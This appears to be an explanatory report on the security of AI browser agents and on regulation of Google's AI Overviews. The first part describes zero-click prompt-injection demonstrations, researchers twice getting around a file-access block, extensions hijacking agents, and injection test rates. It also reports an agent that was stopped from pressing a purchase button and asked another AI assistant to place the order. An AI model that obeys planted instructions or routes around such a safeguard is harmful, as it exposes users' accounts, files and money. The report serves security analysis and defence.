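CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the companies issued fixes while others described the behaviour as intended. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files, and Zenity got around the block twice. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, Anthropic and OpenAI received reports between December 2025 and January 2026, but the problems were still unpatched in August.

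In *PleaseFix*, Zenity co-founder Bargury (2026) calls them "design choices, not vulnerabilities". That is largely right for an agent that works across several logged-in sites, because it could not do much of its job without that access. It is less convincing for local files, because an agent rarely needs them to accept a meeting. Zenity sells protection for AI agents and announced $125 million in new funding that week, so it benefits from alarm about such agents.

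Agents also make older kinds of attack more serious. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an ordinary software flaw that let a malicious browser extension take control of Chrome's Gemini panel and, through it, the camera, microphone and local files. Google fixed this in January 2026. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that extensions could still manipulate agents in five products. Both attacks work only if the user has installed a malicious extension or one that an attacker has taken over.

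### Have attackers harmed real users?

All of these are demonstrations. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that Zenity's research did not confirm widespread exploitation. But the OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the flaws as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property". The event behind the entry was Zenity's conference talk. Counting such entries as cases of harm would greatly overstate what is known.

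Fortune (2025) reported that soon after OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, people posted examples of successful prompt injections on social media. These examples also came from people testing the browser, not from reports of theft.

As with injuries from health answers, a lack of known victims is only weak evidence of safety. Victims may not notice an attack. In one of Zenity's demonstrations, the task appeared to finish normally while the attacker emptied the password manager. Attackers may also have had little reason to target agents so far, if few people use them and ordinary fraudulent emails still work.

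### Defences and how well they test

Developers train models to ignore instructions in web pages, and add other defences in case the training fails. Brave recommends that agents ask for confirmation before sensitive acts such as sending an email. Companies can also limit where an agent goes and what it can access. Atlas had a "logged out mode", in which the agent worked without the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep users aware of what it was doing on sensitive sites. An agent without access to an email account can't leak its messages even if the model follows a malicious instruction, but it can't answer them either.

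Separate checking models add another layer of defense. In Anthropic's auto mode, one set of checks scans incoming material for text that looks like a planted instruction, and a classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

Anthropic published browser tests of this system in July 2026 with the release of Claude Opus 5. The tests used 129 scenarios, each containing an attack that the agent was certain to see, and allowed ten attempts at each. The results below are for models that wrote out their reasoning before acting.

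| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with any success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described the result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios as a possible turning point, but noted that OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The improvement is large, and for most of these models the checks contributed more to it than the training did. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with about 2% of scenarios being vulnerable. They are not a random sample, because nobody knows which attacks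 criminals will try next.

The attacks may also have been out of date. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, the company generated the browser attacks by testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then applied them to newer ones. Attacks adapted to the newest model and its safeguards might succeed more often. Rates from different tests are also not comparable. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with them. The much higher 31.5% for Opus 4.8 probably reflects harder attacks rather than a weaker model.

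These results are consistent with Zenity's success against Claude in Chrome. Zenity first reported that attack about six months before Opus 5 came out, and Anthropic's figure of zero is for auto mode, not for the mode that asks the user before acting.

The other products are harder to judge. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of the main developers. OpenAI gave a single score for prompt injection through connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email, and Google published no rate. The security firm Gray Swan has compared models from several companies. It found that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against the strongest rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most others were between 24% and 53%. That test covers coding, software tools and operating a computer through its screen, so it is only indirect evidence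 about browsers.

### Which agents remain, and who uses them

OpenAI closed Atlas, the product with the most complete demonstration against it, on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after launch. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app, which can carry out tasks on websites, and to a Chrome extension. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes this as a reshuffle rather than a retreat from browsing. The test results for Atlas may not apply to the app or the extension, but both still have to read pages written by strangers.

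The other four products in Zenity's demonstration were still available, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. The September research on extensions included all four.

There are no good public figures for how many people let an agent act for them. OpenAI's closure notice does not include the number of Atlas users. Total user counts for browsers are a poor substitute. Brave had more than 100 million users in October 2025, before it offered them agentic browsing. Many people who have Gemini in Chrome may never open it, or may use it only to summarise pages. The number of people exposed to these attacks is therefore very uncertain.

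### Why one success in a thousand can be too many

If an attack reaches *n* agents and succeeds against each with probability *p*, the attacker can expect *n* × *p* successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious email reaches a million people who ask an agent to summarise their inbox, and that it works against one in a thousand of them. The attacker would get into about 1,000 accounts at almost no cost. Anthropic says in its September document that an attacker doesn't need to target anyone, because the same email can reach every inbox.

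The risk to one person may look acceptable, depending on what her agent can access. If the agent met one such attack a month, and each had a 0.1% chance of succeeding, her chance of at least one successful attack in a year would be 1 − 0.999¹², or about 1.2%. Many people would accept that risk to save time comparing hotel prices, but not if the agent could access their bank accounts.

Attackers can also try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. The lower rates suggest that some situations are much easier to attack than others. An attacker who finds an easy one can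 then repeat the attack on many people.

Real attackers have disadvantages that these tests leave out. Anthropic points out that attackers usually don't know exactly what system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. For example, an email provider might block a message after the first few thousand copies. But an attacker can subscribe to the same product and practise on their own account before sending anything. It would also be useful to know how often people fall for similar tricks in their own email, since an imperfect agent could still be safer than its user.

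### What can a user judge before approving an action?

When an agent asks for approval, the user sees the action it proposes and can often recognise a wrong recipient, an unfamiliar delivery address or a price that is too high. But she usually can't see the text that led the agent to propose the action. In one of Zenity's Atlas demonstrations, the user had asked to sign up for a newsletter, so a request for permission to open another page would have looked like the next step in signing up.

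A single approval may also fail to cover the combined effect of a series of steps. When OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from pressing the final purchase button on Amazon, the agent asked Amazon's AI assistant to place the order. The rule against pressing the button did not cover a chat message with the same effect. Requiring approval does not guarantee protection either, since Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome worked even in "ask before acting" mode.

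Wang and colleagues tried a more specific kind of confirmation. Their program labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from, and keeps the label when the agent rewrites the text. If the agent is about to enter the text on a different site, the program stops and prompts the user for approval. This prevented every unauthorised transfer in their tests and slowed the browser by only 2% to 6%. However, they count any transfer the user approves as authorised, so the result shows that the program prompts users at the right moment but doesn't show whether they would decide correctly.

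People would see many such requests, because moving information between sites is a common reason to use an agent. If 499 of every 500 requests were harmless, someone who always clicked "yes" would be right 99.8% of the time but would still approve every theft. People would come to see reading the requests as a waste of time. In the video experiment by Møller and colleagues, people similarly checked the source less as they got used to accurate answers.

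The content of the request also matters. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people caught more errors when they saw source passages than when they read an AI-written explanation. An explanation is even riskier here, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction may also describe its action misleadingly. A safer request would come from the browser's ordinary code and show the exact data and its destination, such as the text of three emails and the address of the shop that would receive them. The woman with the two tabs could judge that request without knowing what prompt injection is.

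She would judge such requests better if they were rare. Checking models could handle routine steps and leave payments, messages and password changes to her. Limiting the agent's access would reduce the harm from a mistake. Zenity's Stav Cohen advises people to assume that an attacker will take control of the agent and to remove any access it doesn't need. Notebookcheck suggests not signing in to a main email account in an AI browser. The agent then couldn't summarise that inbox, which is one of the tasks companies build these agents to do.

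## What regulators and courts have required

Users can limit what a browser agent can access, but readers and publishers have little control over how Google produces its AI answers. Regulators have begun to set rules for these answers, and the British rules are the most detailed. Since 3 December 2026, Google has had to let websites keep their content out of AI Overviews shown to people in the United Kingdom. It must also take reasonable steps to clearly and accurately credit the sites it does use, though the rules do not require the answers themselves to be correct.

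Regulators in the European Union are still investigating AI Overviews for possible antitrust violations, and a separate rule requires large search engines to assess the risks they create. Courts in the United States and Germany have started to decide who is responsible when an AI answer contains a false claim about someone.

### Britain's power over Google Search

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity. The CMA says the company must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity. It also says the status does not imply that the company has broken competition law. The CMA can then impose rules called conduct requirements. Each rule must promote fair dealing, open choices or trust and transparency, and its burdens must be proportionate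 to its aim.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google strategic market status in general search in October 2025. In January 2026 it proposed a conduct requirement to protect publishers, which it defines as anyone who puts content on the web. A site that wanted visitors from Google had to let Google's crawler in, and Google could then use the same pages for AI Overviews. Blocking Google-Extended did not keep a site's pages out of AI Overviews, and the settings that did also removed its snippets from ordinary search results.

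The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (3 June 2026), requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from training and from grounding, in which the model writes its answer from retrieved pages. The CMA extended the training control to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular use, after publishers warned that Google could otherwise train its search models on pages it was no longer allowed to retrieve. Google does not have to remove anything a model has already learned.

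The control over grounding must work for single pages as well as whole sections of a site, so a newspaper could withhold its investigations but not its recipes. Google has until March 2027 to provide the page-level version. Google may not lower a site's ordinary search ranking for opting out, or pay someone else to crawl the site to get around the opt-out. It may still use open-source datasets that contain the withheld pages, though many publishers objected.

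The requirement covers publishers in any country, but only for answers shown to users in the UK. Google began testing its own opt-out on the day of the decision and plans to offer it worldwide, according to Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*.

### Why a publisher might stay in

InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026) explains that sites opting out get no visits from Google's AI features. The AI overview usually still appears, because Google can write it from other sites. A publisher that opts out on its own therefore loses its links in the overview and probably regains few of the clicks that overviews take from ordinary results.

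The opt-out is worth more to a publisher whose content is hard to replace, such as the only newspaper to report on a council meeting, at least until another site rewrites the story. Large publishers could also gain bargaining power by opting out together.

Some publishers told the CMA that overviews were too prominent for them to opt out in practice, and asked it to speed up its work on fair payment. The CMA replied that it would monitor whether publishers could secure payment and take further measures if needed. Google must report how many publishers use each control, which will help show whether publishers really have a choice.

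The CMA expects readers to benefit because publishers that keep their visitors can afford to produce better content. But if reliable publishers withdraw their pages from AI Overviews and careless ones don't, the overviews will have worse pages to draw on.

### What the attribution rule requires

The January proposal would have required Google to attribute content "sufficiently", and the accompanying notes referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that it could not easily identify those sources and might have to display dozens of irrelevant links. The CMA agreed that both terms were ambiguous.

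Under the final wording, Google must take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to reach it. It may consider user experience, design and the diversity of sources. Many publishers had asked for "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard, but the CMA did not want to prescribe a design.

This wording should rule out some of the failures that the broadcasters found in the Gemini chatbot, such as crediting claims to CBC News without citing a CBC page. It is less clear whether attribution counts as accurate when an overview links to the right page but misreports it, as in the question about the river near Goldsboro. Publishers mainly need Google to name the right site, but readers also need the page to support the sentence. An overview that accurately repeated Germain's hot-dog page and linked to it would probably comply.

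The CMA also dropped a proposal for Google to disclose measurements of how factual its AI answers are. It reasoned that AI answers can never be completely accurate, and that Google would be at a disadvantage if it alone disclosed figures, because nobody could compare them with its rivals'. It also said it had seen no evidence that Google was less factual than comparable services. This last reason is weak because such evidence is hard to get when no company has to publish its error rate. The concern about comparison is better founded, but it supports requiring figures from every large AI search service, which the CMA cannot do through a rule for Google.

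Google must still explain what it does to ensure and measure factuality. The CMA rejected a dedicated complaints process for attribution as too onerous, given the billions of sites in Google's index. But according to its August summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must explain how publishers can report wrong or missing attribution. The summary mentions no similar way for readers to report dangerous errors.

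### Google's case against the rules

Google argued that it already had every reason to credit sources and get facts right, because people want good answers. That incentive applies only to errors that users notice. Google also offered its "thumbs down" button as evidence that it corrects systematic problems, but users can report only the errors they notice.

Google also warned that page-level controls would require constant re-crawling and that a fine-tuning control could make its ranking worse. During the consultation, it later told the CMA that page-level controls were feasible within nine months and that it did not expect to need an additional control for fine-tuning. The CMA found no evidence that page-level controls would require more crawling.

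A stronger objection is that the rules apply only to Google, while rival AI companies can use the same web pages under general copyright law without offering these controls. The CMA answers that Google is different because publishers depend on it for visitors and cannot easily refuse its crawler. That is a good reason for the opt-out, but a weaker one for applying attribution rules only to Google, since people reading ChatGPT's answers need to know the source just as much.

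Google also argued that disclosing information about factuality would mainly help people who want to manipulate its systems. A detailed account of how it checks claims could help someone plant a false page, but an overall error rate for health questions would be of little use to them.

The CMA largely accepted Google's position on traffic data. Publishers wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google replied that people move between the two and that separate figures would be less reliable, and the final rule requires only combined figures. The duty to report clicks for UK users began on 3 December, according to *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen* (Dobler, 2026).

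### The European antitrust case

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google had imposed unfair terms on publishers and put rival AI developers at a disadvantage, as DW reported. Its concerns include whether publishers are paid for their content and whether they can refuse to have it used. Unlike the CMA, the Commission must show that Google broke competition law. European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use* notes that the investigation has no legal deadline.

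The British rule may affect the European Commission's decision. *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, describes a July questionnaire in which the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's opt-out and what would influence their choice. Google may avoid a fine if the Commission concludes that the opt-out meets its concerns.

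Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, and five groups of French publishers have since submitted evidence from the launch in an EU case against the company. Fines in the case can reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). The European Commission has separately fined Google €460 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest technology companies, but AI Overviews were not part of that finding (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

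### Are AI Overviews and ChatGPT covered by the EU's risk rules?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets stricter rules for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Providers of these search engines must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create, and must pay for an independent audit. These risks include illegal content and negative effects on health, children, elections and fundamental rights, including media pluralism.

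The EU's Digital Services Act covers AI Overviews as part of Google Search, which the European Commission designated as a very large online search engine in 2023. In March 2024, the Commission asked Google and Microsoft how they were dealing with the risks of generative AI, including false answers, in Google Search and Bing.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT's search function under the Digital Services Act, but the duties do not apply until January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of people in the EU who use the search function at 159.1 million. They point out that many more use ChatGPT without a web search, and it is unsettled how far the duties apply to those conversations.

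The DSA could do more for readers than the British requirement, because it covers harm to health and elections as well as the treatment of publishers. But it sets no maximum error rate, and the company makes the first assessment of its own risks. The latest yearly risk reports were coming out at the end of 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes such reports as long, legalistic and often hard to understand, and the publication that ran it built a search tool to help people read them.

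### Whose words are they?

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview. According to its complaint, the overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices, and customers cancelled contracts as a result.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects search engines in the United States from most claims over other people's words, because courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's snippet had shortened text from a legal document so that a man's name appeared next to words about a different case, which involved indecency with a child. A federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected Google because the words came from someone else's page.

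That reasoning fits an AI Overview less well, because Google's model writes new sentences and the protection does not extend to information that a company helped to create. Google's argument for protection is strongest when an overview closely repeats a false page, and weakest when no cited page contains the claim. Whether an overview's claims match its cited pages could therefore matter in court as well as to readers.

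In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the best-known American ruling on a false AI answer, a Georgia court decided for OpenAI on grounds other than Section 230. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he soon established that the claim was false. It also found no proof of negligence and no basis for damages.

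Walters's case is a poor guide to cases about false AI Overviews. The journalist had chosen to use a chatbot, had the means to check the claim and didn't publish it. A homeowner who searches for a solar company hasn't asked for an AI answer and may call a different company without checking the claim.

German courts have been more willing to hold companies responsible. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok made a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement. The same month, a Frankfurt court rejected a request from an association of doctors, which said that an AI Overview about penis-lengthening surgery was false. The court found that the overview as a whole was not wrong, but accepted that a false overview could break competition law.

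These cases mainly protect people and companies that an AI answer names. Someone who follows a wrong overview about a liver test would need a different claim, which would probably be harder to win because they would have to show that the overview caused their injury. A court order against one answer may also fail to prevent similar answers to reworded questions, as Google's own removals did.

### Matching measures to problems

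Researchers have proposed or tested several further measures, most of which would help readers more directly than an opt-out does.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Mainly protects | Required by the British rule or the DSA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out from AI answers | Google uses a site's pages in answers that take its visitors | Publishers | Britain |
| Data on clicks and impressions | Sites cannot tell what AI answers are worth to them | Publishers | Britain, combined across features |
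| Citation and source passage for each claim | Links that people don't open or that don't support the sentence | Readers | Not specifically |
| Marks on disputed or thinly sourced claims | Confident answers based on conflicting pages or a single page | Readers | Not specifically |
| Disclosure of activation rules | Unannounced decisions about which subjects get AI answers | Readers | Not specifically |
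| Data access for researchers | Outsiders cannot see what people were shown or what they did next | Both | EU |

The experiment by Irons and colleagues suggests that a citation for each claim would be most useful with the supporting passage beside it. This would also help publishers, because misreporting of their work would be easier to notice. It would not help when the cited page is itself false. Marking disputed claims could help in that case if another page disagrees. In a data void no other page does, so the mark would have to show that the claim has only one source.

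Google could disclose its rules for when AI Overviews appear without helping spammers much. For example, a dated notice that AI Overviews now appear for Covid searches would have established when that change happened, without revealing how Google ranks pages or detects manipulation.

Readers might also benefit if they could switch search engines more easily. The CMA (2026) has proposed measures to help people choose their search provider on Android phones and in Chrome. KGI (2026), an institute at Georgetown University, argued in March that the CMA's wider package would do little to give rival search engines the data and distribution they need. The CMA has since updated its proposals on choosing a provider. Even a well-designed choice screen would not let people see Google's ordinary results without the overviews.

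Access to data would make the other measures easier to test. Under the DSA, approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers can use data publicly accessible on the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using its access to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. AI Overviews launched in France on 22 July. With Google's records of searches and clicks from before and after that date, researchers could compare the change in visits to French news sites from searches that gained an overview with the change from similar searches that did not.
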